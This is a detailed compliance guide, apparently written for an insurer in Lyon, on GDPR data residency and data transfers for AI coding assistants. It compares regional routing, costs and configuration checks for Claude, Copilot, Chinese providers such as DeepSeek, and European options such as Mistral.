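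Developers can also set Codex to send requests through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several suppliers. AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026) lists prices that match OpenAI's own. The available regions depend on the model, so the insurer has to check the regions for each model it wants to use. It should also check which company is its processor, since this can depend on whether requests go through Bedrock or directly to OpenAI.

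### Claude, where the answer depends on the route

A customer in the EU cannot get European processing by buying Claude directly from Anthropic. Anthropic's web page *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* describes Claude as available "with regional data residency and inference", but this is true only of some other ways of buying it.

Anthropic's own platform has two location settings. One controls where the model runs and accepts only "us" or "global", meaning any location with capacity. The other controls where Anthropic stores data and runs supporting work such as code execution, and its only value is "us". Cornelißen described these limits in August, and Anthropic's *Data residency* still listed them in late November 2026. Organisations on the Claude Enterprise plan have a similar choice. Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization* describes a location setting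 that restricts processing to the United States.

On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, by contrast, the customer chooses the region through the address or model name in each request. The table shows the current situation for each route and gives a date where the latest information is from before November.

| Route to Claude | Where the model can run | Claude models with European processing |
|---|---|---|
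| Anthropic's API, including Claude Platform on AWS and the Anthropic-managed version on Google Cloud | United States or global | None |
| Amazon Bedrock | Several EU regions together, or Ireland or Stockholm alone | Opus 5; also Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 (August) |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed version | Several European regions together | Opus 5, Sonnet 5 |
| GitHub Copilot with the EU policy on | EU | Opus 5, 4.8 and 4.7, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 (September) |
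| Microsoft Copilot | EU Data Boundary, due by the end of 2026 | Most Claude models, but not Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |

The product names make mistakes likely. Claude Platform on AWS gives access to Anthropic's own platform through an AWS account, with Anthropic's location settings, but a buyer could reasonably assume that it runs in their company's usual AWS region. AWS (2026) presents it and Bedrock as the two ways to use Opus 5, and attributes regional residency only to Bedrock. Google Cloud also has two versions, one managed by Google and one by Anthropic, and the Google Cloud page for Opus 5 lists Europe as a location.

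Microsoft Foundry is another route, but Anthropic gives a regional price there only for a US data zone. The insurer should get written confirmation of any European option before relying on it.

Bedrock and the Google-managed service are the practical choices for a team that wants to use Claude Code, which can send its requests to either of them instead of Anthropic's API. On both routes, telemetry, error reports and the feedback command are off by default, according to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, so the administrator only has to make sure nobody turns them on.

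### The EU Data Boundary and the change on 9 December

Microsoft Copilot is the assistant in Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office products. Microsoft also owns GitHub, but GitHub Copilot is a different service, and an administrator has to configure the two separately. Microsoft Copilot also includes a coding product, Copilot Code.

The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's contractual commitment to store and process data for its online services within the EU and the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). On 5 November, Microsoft executive Lamanna (2026) announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that Claude in Microsoft Copilot would move inside the boundary by the end of the year. At the time, it was outside the boundary and off by default for European customers.

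Microsoft will change that default on 9 December, enabling Claude for every European customer whose administrator has never touched the setting, according to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026). Claude stays off if an administrator has explicitly disabled it. An insurer that has not finished its assessment should therefore disable it explicitly before that date. It can also do so later, but employees may have used Claude by then.

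Organisations that already use Claude in Microsoft Copilot don't need to do anything, because Microsoft will move the processing once the European service is available. The insurer should treat its requests to Claude as leaving the boundary until Microsoft confirms the move for the insurer's account.

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have a separate switch, which stays off unless an administrator turns it on. Anthropic then stores the data, and Microsoft's data processing agreement does not apply. The insurer would need to assess these models as a different service, even though employees would find them in the same menu.

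### One region or several

Cloud companies offer three ways to direct a request. With a single fixed region, one data centre area handles every request. Geographic routing lets the provider move each request between regions in the same part of the world, and global routing lets it use any supported region. AWS's *Regional availability by models* recommends geographic routing for rules that apply to a whole territory, and gives the GDPR as an example.

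This is sound advice for most organisations in the EU. The GDPR treats Ireland and Spain alike, so moving a prompt between them is not a transfer. Geographic routing also makes developers less likely to wait when one region is full. A fixed region makes sense if a client contract or national rule names a particular country.

A company may not have this choice in the region it already uses. In August, Cornelißen found no Claude model on Bedrock that would run solely within the Frankfurt, Zurich or Paris region. The insurer in Lyon could still send its requests to the Paris region and use the EU profile, a setting that determines where Bedrock may route them. For Opus 5, Bedrock could then run the model in Paris, Frankfurt, Stockholm, Milan, Ireland or Spain, according to AWS's *Claude Opus 5*.

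The possible destinations also depend on the region a request is sent from. If the insurer's British office sends a request from the London region through the same EU profile, London is added to the list, and Zurich is likewise added for requests from Zurich. Processing the data there is lawful because the United Kingdom and Switzerland, though outside the EU, have adequacy decisions, but it would break a promise to a client that data stay in the EU.

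Opus 5 can run entirely in Ireland or Stockholm, but only through the newer of Bedrock's two endpoints. That endpoint supports fewer ways of sending requests, and AWS recommends the older one for new applications. The administrator should check that the coding assistant works with the newer endpoint before promising a fixed region.

On Google Cloud, choosing a fixed European region can mean using an older model. Opus 5, released in July 2026, and Sonnet 5, released in June, are available in Europe only through a multi-region endpoint, which distributes requests across several European regions. Google Cloud's page *Claude Opus 4.5* lists one fixed European region, `europe-west1` in Belgium, for that model, which was released in November 2025. Even for that region, Google gives the location of machine-learning processing as Europe "multi-region", so a customer that needs processing in Belgium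 alone should ask Google to confirm in writing that it will stay there.

Geographic routing can also leave out the newest models. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists no EU profile, so developers can call the model from Bedrock's Frankfurt, Paris or Stockholm regions only with global routing. Customers must also let AWS keep prompts and answers for possible review by Amazon staff. AWS says this happens "within the AWS boundary", which means inside Amazon's systems but not necessarily inside the EU. A team that wants Fable will probably have to give up regional processing, at least for now.

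AWS warns that at least one Opus 5 profile belongs to a group with a limited selection of models, and that future versions may never be available there. The insurer should check whether this warning covers the EU profile before building its tools around it.

Global routing adds a legal problem because the provider may send a request to any country where it has capacity, including countries without an adequacy decision. A transfer impact assessment has to describe the destination, and the insurer cannot do that properly if the destination may change with each request. If the insurer does use Anthropic's own platform, the US-only setting is easier to justify than "global" because there is only one country to assess.

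### What a region costs

The usual surcharge is 10%. GitHub applies it by deducting 10% more AI credits, the units in which it measures Copilot use, for the same task. Google Cloud charges 10% more for regional endpoints than for global ones for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later models, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Vertex AI*. AWS says that it adds no surcharge for geographic routing but charges less for some models with global routing, so geographic routing still costs more for those models.

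ChatGPT Enterprise includes data residency at no extra cost. Anthropic charges 10% more for US-only processing on its own platform, and this surcharge does not give European customers processing in a European region.

Suppose 40 developers at the insurer use Claude Opus 5 as an agent. Each month, each developer's requests contain 200 million input tokens, of which the provider reads 96% from its cache, and the model writes 2 million output tokens. The third-party price list LLM Reference's *Claude Opus 5 on GCP Vertex AI* gave these prices in October:

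| Monthly use per developer | Price per million tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 192 million input tokens read from the cache | $0.50 | $96 |
| 8 million new input tokens, stored in the cache for five minutes | $6.25 | $50 |
| 2 million output tokens | $25.00 | $50 |
| **Total** | | **$196** |

The team of 40 developers would spend 40 × $196 = $7,840 a month without an EU region. The 10% surcharge for an EU region would raise this to $8,624, an increase of $784 a month or $9,408 a year. The extra cost is $19.60 a month for each developer, which is small compared with a salary.

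The surcharge depends heavily on the usage assumed. Developers who run several agents all day could use ten times as much, which would bring the surcharge to $7,840 a month. The insurer can estimate its own surcharge by multiplying last month's usage charges by 0.10, leaving out fixed fees per user because the surcharges at GitHub and the cloud companies apply to usage.

Other costs may be larger. The insurer may need a more expensive plan to qualify for a region, and staff will need time to create new workspaces, replace keys and test the settings. Developers may also spend more time correcting the regional model's work if it is weaker than the model they would otherwise use. A trial on the insurer's own repositories would give a better estimate of that extra time than a published benchmark.

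### Configuration errors and how to find them

An administrator who chooses a suitable product can still send data to the wrong place. These are the most likely errors and how to notice each one.

| Error | What happens | How an administrator can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody turned on the Copilot policy | Copilot can use models outside the EU | The policy page shows it as disabled; the menu includes models that are not on the EU list; usage lacks the 10% surcharge |
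| A developer copied a global model name into the settings | Bedrock may run the model anywhere in the world | The model name starts with `global.` and not `eu.` |
| The team bought Claude Platform on AWS in place of Bedrock | Anthropic runs the model in the United States or elsewhere | Each API answer has a field called `inference_geo`, which shows where the model ran |
| The ChatGPT workspace has European storage only | The model may run outside Europe | The general settings show a "Data Residency Region" but no "Inference Residency Region" |
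| A developer connected an outside service | Prompts or search terms go to another company | The administration console lists connected services that the insurer has not approved |
| The provider changed a default | Employees gain access to a model that nobody assessed | A new model appears in the menu; the provider's notices announce the change |

The global model name is especially easy to use by mistake, because AWS's sample code for Opus 5 uses `global.anthropic.claude-opus-5` and a server in Virginia. A developer who follows the sample will start without a European region, and everything will appear to work. Claude Code may also use a second, smaller model for background tasks, so the administrator needs to check both model names.

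On AWS, the insurer can prevent this mistake with a permission rule that blocks the global profiles, so that a developer who uses the wrong name gets an error message. When AWS moves a request to another region, the audit log, AWS CloudTrail, records which region processed it, and the administrator can search the log for any region outside the approved list. AWS can change a profile's destination regions, and the `GetInferenceProfile` command returns the current list.

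The best evidence of where a request was processed is a record that the provider creates for each request, such as the CloudTrail entry or Anthropic's `inference_geo` field. The settings page is weaker evidence because it shows what someone configured and may not cover every feature. The location of the server that the editor contacts is not reliable evidence, because a request for Fable 5.1 can arrive in Frankfurt and continue to another continent, and the developer's computer will show only the connection to Frankfurt.

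The insurer can test all of this with invented data before developers start work. An administrator sends one request from each approved tool, using completion, chat and agent mode, and saves the provider's record of where the model ran. The administrator then tries to select a model outside the list, open Codex Web and start a web search. Each attempt should fail if the insurer has not approved the feature. The test is worth repeating every month and after any notice about new models, because the regional lists can change within a month.

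If the test finds a mistake, the administrator should correct the setting, then use the logs to find out which requests left the region and what they contained. A request that went to the United States may still have been lawful if the recipient was certified or the standard contractual clauses applied. The insurer's legal position is weaker if global routing sent personal data to a country it never assessed. Either way, it should check what it told customers and clients about the location of their data, since it may have broken a contract even if the transfer was lawful.

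## Using Chinese providers directly

The insurer could also buy access to a model directly from its Chinese developer. This would send prompts to the developer, which does not happen when the insurer selects Moonshot's Kimi in GitHub Copilot or runs a Chinese open-weight model on a European server. Sending personal data to the developer's service requires a data processing agreement and, if the data go to China, a legal basis for the transfer, but DeepSeek's standard terms provide neither.

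### DeepSeek's app and API

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, offers a chat app and a paid API that coding assistants can use. Its *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 29 April, apply to the API. The customer contracts with the Hangzhou company under the law of mainland China, and any lawsuit goes to the courts where the company has its registered office.

The API terms mention the "delegation of personal information processing" to DeepSeek, and DeepSeek offers technical support when people ask to access or erase their data. But the terms do not require DeepSeek to follow the customer's instructions, name its sub-processors, delete the data when the contract ends or accept an audit, so they do not meet the requirements of Article 28. DeepSeek can also change the terms with seven days' notice on its website, and treats continued use as acceptance. The insurer can ask DeepSeek's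 sales staff for a separate agreement, but should send no personal data until both sides have signed one.

DeepSeek's role is less clear under its 2026 API terms. The earlier terms (DeepSeek, 2025) applied DeepSeek's privacy policy to personal information that customers provided "as the data subject", meaning information about themselves. The 2026 terms omit those words, so DeepSeek could argue that the policy also covers a policyholder's details in a developer's prompt, and that it may use those details for its own purposes. The old version was still on DeepSeek's US-English page in June 2026, so the insurer should save a dated copy of any terms it accepts.

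DeepSeek's privacy policy would be a poor basis for handling customer records. In the February version, DeepSeek (2026) states that it will "directly collect, process and store" personal data in China. It keeps what users enter for as long as they have an account, and may keep personal data longer to improve its services. Companies in its group may use the data to train models. DeepSeek also tells users not to enter sensitive data such as health information, which would rule out the call-centre notes in the insurer's billing log.

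The general terms cover both the app and the API. Under the March version, DeepSeek may use prompts and answers to improve its technology after removing anything that could identify a person (DeepSeek, 2026). Removing every identifying detail from code and logs is difficult, so the insurer should not rely on this safeguard. Users can refuse this use by turning off "Improve the model for everyone", but the insurer should ask whether the switch applies to API requests, because the API terms have no separate rule on training.

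DeepSeek has appointed Prighter, a company that represents foreign businesses, as its EU representative under Article 27 of the GDPR. This gives policyholders and regulators someone to contact in Europe, but it doesn't change where the data is stored or replace a data processing agreement.

### Kimi, GLM, Qwen and the coding subscriptions

Other Chinese developers' terms vary widely. The table shows DeepSeek's terms from February to April 2026 and the other companies' terms as of March. The row for Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, describes its Chinese platform. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, sells its coding plan through its cloud business, Volcengine.

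| Service | Training on prompts or code | How long the provider keeps them | How to refuse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek app and API | Yes, after removing identifying details | While the account exists, or longer for some purposes | A switch in the account; ask about the API |
| Moonshot's Kimi | Yes | No stated period | By email |
| Z.ai's GLM and CodeGeeX | Yes, under a permanent licence | After the agreement ends, in anonymised form | No option in the user agreement |
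| Alibaba's Tongyi Lingma, a coding assistant | Not on code; chat messages that users rate may be used without the code | Does not store code | Not needed for code |
| ByteDance's Volcengine Coding Plan | Yes, under a permanent licence | Permanently | Ending the permission also ends the service |

Alibaba offers terms at least as strict on training as those of US business plans, and its enterprise version can run in a private part of the cloud. Moonshot was willing to negotiate a data processing agreement with business customers, but its default terms for them were the same as for individuals. The insurer should therefore read the agreement for the exact product and web address it will use. Z.ai's international service, for example, may have different terms from its Chinese platform.

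Coding subscriptions are easy to overlook. For a flat monthly fee, developers can use a Chinese model in a tool they already have, such as Claude Code, just by changing the address to which the tool sends its requests. The insurer may have approved Claude Code with Amazon Bedrock, but after this change the same program sends prompts to a different company. Administrators should lock the address in the program's settings and block unapproved addresses on the company network.

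Privacy settings may also do less than their names suggest. After turning off telemetry in Trae, ByteDance's code editor, a researcher still recorded about 500 network requests and 26 megabytes of uploads within seven minutes. ByteDance replied that the setting controlled only telemetry from Visual Studio Code, the editor Trae is built on. Trae's Chinese enterprise edition offers private deployment with no code stored in the cloud.

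Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have used companies in Singapore to contract with customers outside China. Singapore has no adequacy decision either, so the insurer would still need standard contractual clauses and a transfer impact assessment. If engineers in China can access the data, the assessment must cover Chinese law as well.

A European region could help more, if one is available for the model the insurer wants. Alibaba Cloud has data centres in Frankfurt, but the insurer would have to check where the model runs, who provides support and which company signs the contract. If that company is in Singapore, there may still be a transfer even when the servers are in Germany.

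### Why a transfer to China is harder to justify

The standard contractual clauses bind the Chinese provider but not the Chinese government. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and its counter-espionage, anti-terrorism and cybersecurity laws also require companies to help the authorities. The insurer's assessment must establish whether these laws could cover the prompts it sends, what limits apply in practice and whether a policyholder in France could challenge misuse.

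For a transfer to the US, the insurer can rely on the European Commission's analysis of US limits on surveillance and the US complaint procedure. No such analysis exists for China, so the insurer would have to commission its own from lawyers who know Chinese security law.

The insurer could try to show that the authorities would have no interest in its data, or that the relevant laws do not apply to its provider in practice. This argument might be plausible for a few developers' names in a pricing program, but it is much harder to defend for claims files, which can contain medical and financial details about thousands of people. In either case, the insurer needs evidence, as TikTok found when it defended its own assessments.

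### The TikTok decision and appeal

TikTok stored European users' data in the United States and Singapore, and staff in China accessed it remotely. TikTok relied on standard contractual clauses and had carried out several transfer impact assessments, according to Arthur Cox's *Data Transfers in 2025*. In *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025), the law firm Simmons & Simmons described the case as the first enforcement action on data transfers concerning China and the first concerning remote access.

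The Irish Data Protection Commission (2025), TikTok's lead regulator in the EU, found that TikTok had not shown that data it transferred to China received protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU. TikTok had identified Chinese anti-terrorism, counter-espionage and other laws that differed materially from EU standards, but had not adequately addressed the access to data that these laws could allow. The regulator ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers. It fined the company €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for not properly informing users about them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *International data transfers* (2026).

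TikTok appealed, and the Irish High Court put the orders on hold in November 2025. The regulator challenged that pause, but the Supreme Court unanimously left it in place in April 2026 (Irish Examiner, *Supreme Court finds for TikTok in its dispute*).

In June 2026 the High Court upheld both findings of infringement. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) explains the reasoning. TikTok had argued that a company only needs to satisfy itself that the data will be adequately protected, but the court held that the company must also be able to demonstrate this. A regulator may check whether the company's assessment proves what the company claims, and a gap in it can be enough to establish an infringement. The regulator does not have to study the foreign law itself. The court also confirmed that a privacy notice must name the countries receiving the data.

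The court did find that the regulator had made two errors. It had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law, and it had not explained why Project Clover, TikTok's programme of pseudonymisation and other privacy measures, did not justify different orders. The court therefore cancelled the corrective orders and told the regulator to reconsider them. TikTok can continue the transfers in the meantime, according to The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*.

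The High Court confirmed that the regulator could impose fines but left their amount for a further judgment (McCann FitzGerald, *DPC Annual Report 2025*). *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner* (Mulcahy, 2026) dealt with the fines separately on 30 June. That judgment is worth checking before using the €530 million figure to estimate one's own risk.

In 2025 TikTok also admitted that it had stored some European data in China, contrary to what it had told the regulator during the inquiry. The regulator opened a second inquiry that July. A provider may be wrong about where it stores its data, so the insurer should ask for access logs or an independent audit.

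### Italy and Berlin act against DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 what data it collected and whether it stored them in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it did not operate in Italy and that the GDPR did not apply to it. It had removed its app from Italian app stores, but people could still use the website and existing accounts. On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

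The Garante found that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy, so the GDPR applied. DeepSeek's privacy policy was available only in English and did not properly explain the legal basis for each use of data. The company had no EU representative. Chambers' *Information Technology 2026* adds that the Garante treated storing data in China as a breach of Article 32, on security.

DeepSeek has since rewritten its policy for European users, and told the Greek regulator in May 2025 that it had appointed Prighter. These steps dealt with some of the Garante's objections, but *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the Italian order was still in force in January 2026.

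The Berlin data protection commissioner focused on the transfer of data to China. The commissioner argued that DeepSeek had given no convincing evidence of protection equivalent to the EU's, that Chinese authorities had extensive access rights and that users had no effective remedy. In May 2025 the commissioner asked DeepSeek to comply with the transfer rules or withdraw its apps from German stores, but DeepSeek did neither.

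On 27 June the commissioner notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. The companies had to review the notice but could reject it. They did not remove the app, which was still available in Germany in January 2026.

Christakis and Raj doubt that the Berlin commissioner used the right part of the GDPR. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021*, Chapter V does not apply when someone in the EU gives their own data directly to a controller abroad. IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* says DeepSeek's app works this way, since users send their data to the Chinese company with no European company in between. DeepSeek must still have a legal basis, keep the data secure and inform users, which makes the Garante's reasoning stronger than the Berlin commissioner's.

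This argument would not help the insurer. If its developer sends policyholders' data to DeepSeek, the insurer is a European controller disclosing other people's data to a company in China. That is a transfer under Chapter V, whether the developer uses the API or pastes the records into the app at work.

Several governments have also restricted DeepSeek for security reasons. The Czech government, for example, banned DeepSeek's services from public administration in July 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026). Such a ban does not apply to a private insurer in Lyon, but a public client could include similar limits in its contract with the insurer.

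### What the decisions mean for code

None of these decisions concerned a business API used for programming, and none bans Chinese technology in general. The Irish court did not decide that every transfer to China is unlawful. Its judgment does not bind French regulators or courts, but it interprets the same articles of the GDPR and the *Schrems II* judgment, so the insurer should expect the French regulator to take it seriously.

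The TikTok case is the most relevant of the three because TikTok used the same legal tool that the insurer would need. TikTok could pay for repeated assessments and several expert opinions but still failed to justify its transfers. An insurer with 40 developers is unlikely to do better for data that a model has to read in full. Its main advantage over TikTok is that it can choose to send much less data.

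What the insurer can do with a service like DeepSeek's therefore depends on what is in the prompts:

- **Customer data.** The insurer should not send them. The lack of a data processing agreement is enough to rule this out, even before it considers Chinese law.
- **Developers' names.** The insurer can remove the commit history and send requests through its own server with a single company key, so that the provider does not receive each developer's account details.
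- **Code without personal data.** The GDPR does not prevent the insurer from sending it. The insurer still has to protect its trade secrets and comply with its contracts.

A developer could use the API for code without personal data, working in a container that holds one repository and synthetic test data and has no connection to tickets, logs or live databases. This setup might suit a prototype or an open-source library, but it would not suit an agent that needs to investigate faults in the claims system, where almost any command's output could contain customer data.

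The insurer should also ask which other companies receive its prompts. South Korea's regulator found in 2025 that DeepSeek had sent the full text of users' prompts to Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud business. DeepSeek said this was for security and to improve the service, but the regulator considered sending the text unnecessary. DeepSeek stopped sending new data that April.

### Price and the argument about uneven treatment

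Price is the best reason to consider a Chinese API. In late 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.028 per million tokens for cached input, $0.28 for new input and $0.42 for output. The monthly work that would cost $196 per developer with Claude Opus 5 would have cost about $8.46 at those rates. For 40 developers, the difference would be about $7,500 a month, or $90,000 a year.

The saving could be smaller in practice, because DeepSeek's model at those prices was older than Opus 5, and a weaker model may need more attempts to finish a task. But DeepSeek has also competed on quality. When it released R1 in January 2025, it claimed that the model matched OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the cost.

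The low price also limits what the insurer could recover from DeepSeek, because the API terms cap DeepSeek's liability at the fees the customer has used in the past twelve months. In this example, the cap would be about $4,060 for all 40 developers, which would barely cover a lawyer's first review of a data breach.

Critics argue, with some justification, that European regulators treat Chinese companies more harshly than American ones. Regulators warned the public about DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release. US authorities can also compel providers to hand over Europeans' data, yet the Commission has kept the Data Privacy Framework in place despite the changes at the Federal Trade Commission. Christakis and Raj also point out that restricting DeepSeek may make Europe more dependent on American AI.

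But EU law treats the insurer's data transfers to the two countries differently. The insurer can send data to a certified US company under an adequacy decision, but it can't do so with a Chinese company. People in the EU can also take complaints about US surveillance to the Data Protection Review Court, while the Berlin commissioner found no effective remedy in China. If the Court of Justice rejected the US safeguards, this part of the difference would shrink considerably.

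Some of the difference comes from the companies' choices. OpenAI (2025) publishes a data processing agreement under which customers in the European Economic Area contract with its Irish company. DeepSeek could also set up a European company and offer such an agreement. It changed its practices in South Korea, where it suspended new downloads in February 2025, accepted the regulator's recommendations and resumed the service on 28 April. In Europe, by contrast, it initially denied that the GDPR applied.

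Regulators have also acted against American companies. The Garante blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 over missing privacy information, the legal basis for training and weak age checks. It lifted the block within weeks, after OpenAI made changes, and later fined the company €15 million, which OpenAI appealed. The Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for transferring data to the United States, more than twice the fine it imposed on TikTok.

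The criticism of uneven treatment is therefore fair for some of the public warnings and perhaps for the Berlin commissioner's legal argument, but the insurer must still follow the transfer rules. A Chinese provider could avoid a transfer by running the model in the EU through a European company, with a ban on training and no access from China. Under the EDPB's rule on foreign parent companies, Chinese ownership alone would then not count as a transfer, just as American ownership alone does not. The insurer would still have to judge whether the parent company could obtain the prompts if Chinese authorities demanded them.

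## Using European providers or running open models in Europe

The insurer can avoid most transfer problems if the companies and servers that handle its prompts are all in Europe. It could buy a coding assistant from a European model developer, pay a European cloud company to run an open-weight model, or run an open-weight model on its own machines. Its choice affects how many outside companies see the prompts.

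| Arrangement | Who processes prompts for the insurer | Transfer questions that disappear | What the insurer still has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| European developer's own service | The developer, its cloud hosts and its other suppliers | The transfer to the developer | Where the model runs; suppliers outside the European Economic Area |
| Open-weight model at a European cloud company | The cloud company and its suppliers | Any transfer to the model's developer, which receives nothing | Support access from abroad; the cloud company's owners and subsidiaries |
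| Open-weight model on the insurer's own machines | No outside company | All transfers for inference | Telemetry from the editor, web search, remote maintenance |

The third arrangement needs no data processing agreement for inference, but the insurer is still the controller. Using its own model would not have given it a better reason to feed in 200 customer records. The insurer also takes over work that a provider would otherwise do, such as securing the server, limiting who can read the logs and deleting old prompts. If it rents the server from a cloud company, that company is normally still a processor.

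### Mistral's models and coding tools

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is the main European developer of large language models. Its assistant, Vibe, works in a terminal, in a code editor and on the web, and can also run coding agents remotely. In October 2026, Mistral's *Pricing* listed monthly prices of $14.99 for the Pro plan and $24.99 per user for the Team plan. The Team plan, which has usage limits, would cost the insurer about $1,000 a month for 40 developers. Enterprise customers negotiate a price and can have a private deployment.

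Mistral launched a preview of its best model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October and released the weights later that month. It trained the model from scratch in its own European data centres. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reported that the company is pitching it to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. A customer that has downloaded the weights can keep using them even if Mistral withdraws the model from its service.

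The smaller Mistral Medium 3.5 is also open-weight. According to Mistral's *Devstral 2*, it replaced the company's earlier coding model, Devstral 2, for new integrations in May. Mistral now charges more for Medium 3.5 on its API ($1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens) than for Large 4 ($0.70 and $2.10), but Medium runs on much smaller hardware.

According to Mistral, an administrator can edit a configuration file to make the command-line version of Vibe use a local model or another provider. The insurer could therefore start on Mistral's servers and later move to its own without retraining its developers. Cline and Kilo Code, two open coding agents, offer a similar choice of models and providers.

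Where the insurer buys the model matters as much with Mistral as with Claude. Raconteur points out that Mistral sells its models through Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, even though Mistral argues that Europe should depend less on them. If the insurer buys Large 4 from one of these companies, that company is probably its processor, and Mistral handles personal data only to provide support.

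### Training on customers' code

Mistral's defaults for training are weaker than those of its American competitors' business plans, and its pages have given different answers during 2026.

| Mistral page | Vibe Pro | Vibe Team | Vibe Enterprise | Paid API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Privacy* (May) | No training by default | No training by default | No training by default | No training |
| *Can I opt out…?* (June) | Trains unless the user opts out | No training by default | No training by default | No training by default |
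| *Do you use my user data…?* (November) | Trains unless the user opts out | Trains unless the user opts out | No training by default | Customer can opt out; no default stated |

The first two pages, Mistral's *Privacy* and *Can I opt out of my input or output data being used*, gave conflicting information about the Pro plan. By November, Mistral's *Do you use my user data to train your Artificial Intelligence models?* exempted only Enterprise from training, and the October price list also marked training as "opt-out". A team of 40 would naturally look at the Team plan, so it should assume that training is on.

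An administrator should turn training off before anyone sends a prompt, then check several users' accounts to confirm that the setting applied. Even with training off, a developer on any plan who rates an answer with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button allows Mistral to use the prompt and the answer to improve its models. If a developer gave a poor answer about the billing bug a thumbs-down, Mistral could use the whole log this way. The insurer should hide the buttons if it can, and otherwise tell developers not to use them.

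Mistral's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) makes Mistral a controller for both kinds of training. It also does so for automated checks for misuse, although zero data retention switches these off for the API. In the March version, these terms also deserve attention:

- The description of the data lists no special categories, so it does not cover the health details in the insurer's call-centre notes.
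- A customer has ten days to object to a new sub-processor. If the two sides cannot agree, Mistral may end the contract.
- Customers receive emails about new sub-processors only if they subscribe to them.
- An inspection needs 90 days' notice and an auditor whom both sides choose, and the customer pays for it.

The current version took effect on 27 July, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The insurer should check each of these points in that version and ask for an amendment if any claims data could reach a prompt.

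### Where Mistral runs its models

Choosing a French company does not by itself keep inference in Europe. In an older help page, *Where do you store my data or my Organization's data?*, Mistral promises hosting in the EU by default. Its newer page, *Regional inference*, makes no commitment about where the model runs when a customer uses the standard API address, `api.mistral.ai`. The two pages are compatible if "hosting" means storage, but a reader of the older page could easily think that it also covers inference.

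Customers who need processing to stay in Europe have to use `api.eu.mistral.ai`, which costs 10% more. Mistral runs this service in several data centres in the EU and the European Free Trade Association, so processing may take place in Switzerland. The service does not offer Mistral's Agents, Batch or Files features. The only tools it supports are function calls, in which the program on the developer's machine carries out an action the model specifies, such as opening a file. That should be enough for a command-line agent, but the insurer would need a separate answer about Vibe's remote agents.

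Account details, billing and usage records may still go elsewhere. Mistral also reserves the right to make limited transfers to sub-processors outside the region (*In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, 2026). The insurer should ask who these sub-processors are and whether they receive readable prompts.

Mistral suggests that customers log the address they send a request to, to show that it stayed in Europe. This log proves which service the insurer requested, but not where the model ran. For that, the insurer would be relying on Mistral's contractual promise, so it should ask Mistral for a server-side record or an audit report that covers routing.

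Mistral also has American suppliers. In May, *Mistral AI*, a profile by the European vendor directory Europe Alternatives, named Google Cloud in Ireland as the main host for inference and listed Cloudflare and Sentry among the other suppliers. Mistral also has a subsidiary in California, although its privacy policy names only the French company as controller. Using the Irish servers can avoid a transfer, but US orders can still reach the data, as with an EU region at a US provider.

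Mistral has been reducing this dependence. It says it first used its own computing centres in production in February 2026, and it served the Large 4 preview from them. It also plans a European service for Large 4 that it will run without any other digital service providers. In the same summer, however, it expanded a partnership with Microsoft to get more computing capacity in Europe (Mistral, 2026). The host may therefore differ between models, and the insurer should find out who hosts the model it will use.

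Existing sub-processors can also start processing data in new countries. Schneider (2025), in *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA*, found that Mistral had added the United States to the places where Google Cloud could process its data, having previously listed only Ireland. At the same time, Mistral limited its promise of notice to the "addition or replacement" of a sub-processor, so a new location for an existing one would not trigger an email. The March 2026 agreement uses the same phrase for its email notices. Checking the sub-processor list monthly would catch such a change.

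### JetBrains and European hosts

The insurer can avoid JetBrains AI Assistant's American subcontractors by connecting the assistant to a model on its own server. JetBrains also published Mellum, a small model for code completion, as open weights in 2025. A completion model of that size runs on a single graphics processor or even a good laptop, but it can't work as a coding agent.

Other European products also use US model suppliers. Dust, a French company that builds assistants for businesses, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Fireworks AI in the United States as sub-processors, alongside Mistral in the EU. Customers can switch each of them off. meinGPT's *Security & sovereignty* describes a platform on German servers that also uses Azure OpenAI. Neither product is a coding assistant, but both show why the insurer should check who supplies the models before looking at where the company is based.

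Cloud companies that run open-weight models avoid this problem because they don't need the model's developer. Scaleway and OVHcloud in France both sell access to such models through an API that many coding agents can connect to. Ubicloud runs open models in Hetzner's German data centres, and meinGPT uses it for that purpose. In August, Mistral announced that it would also host GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, under the same regional controls as its own models.

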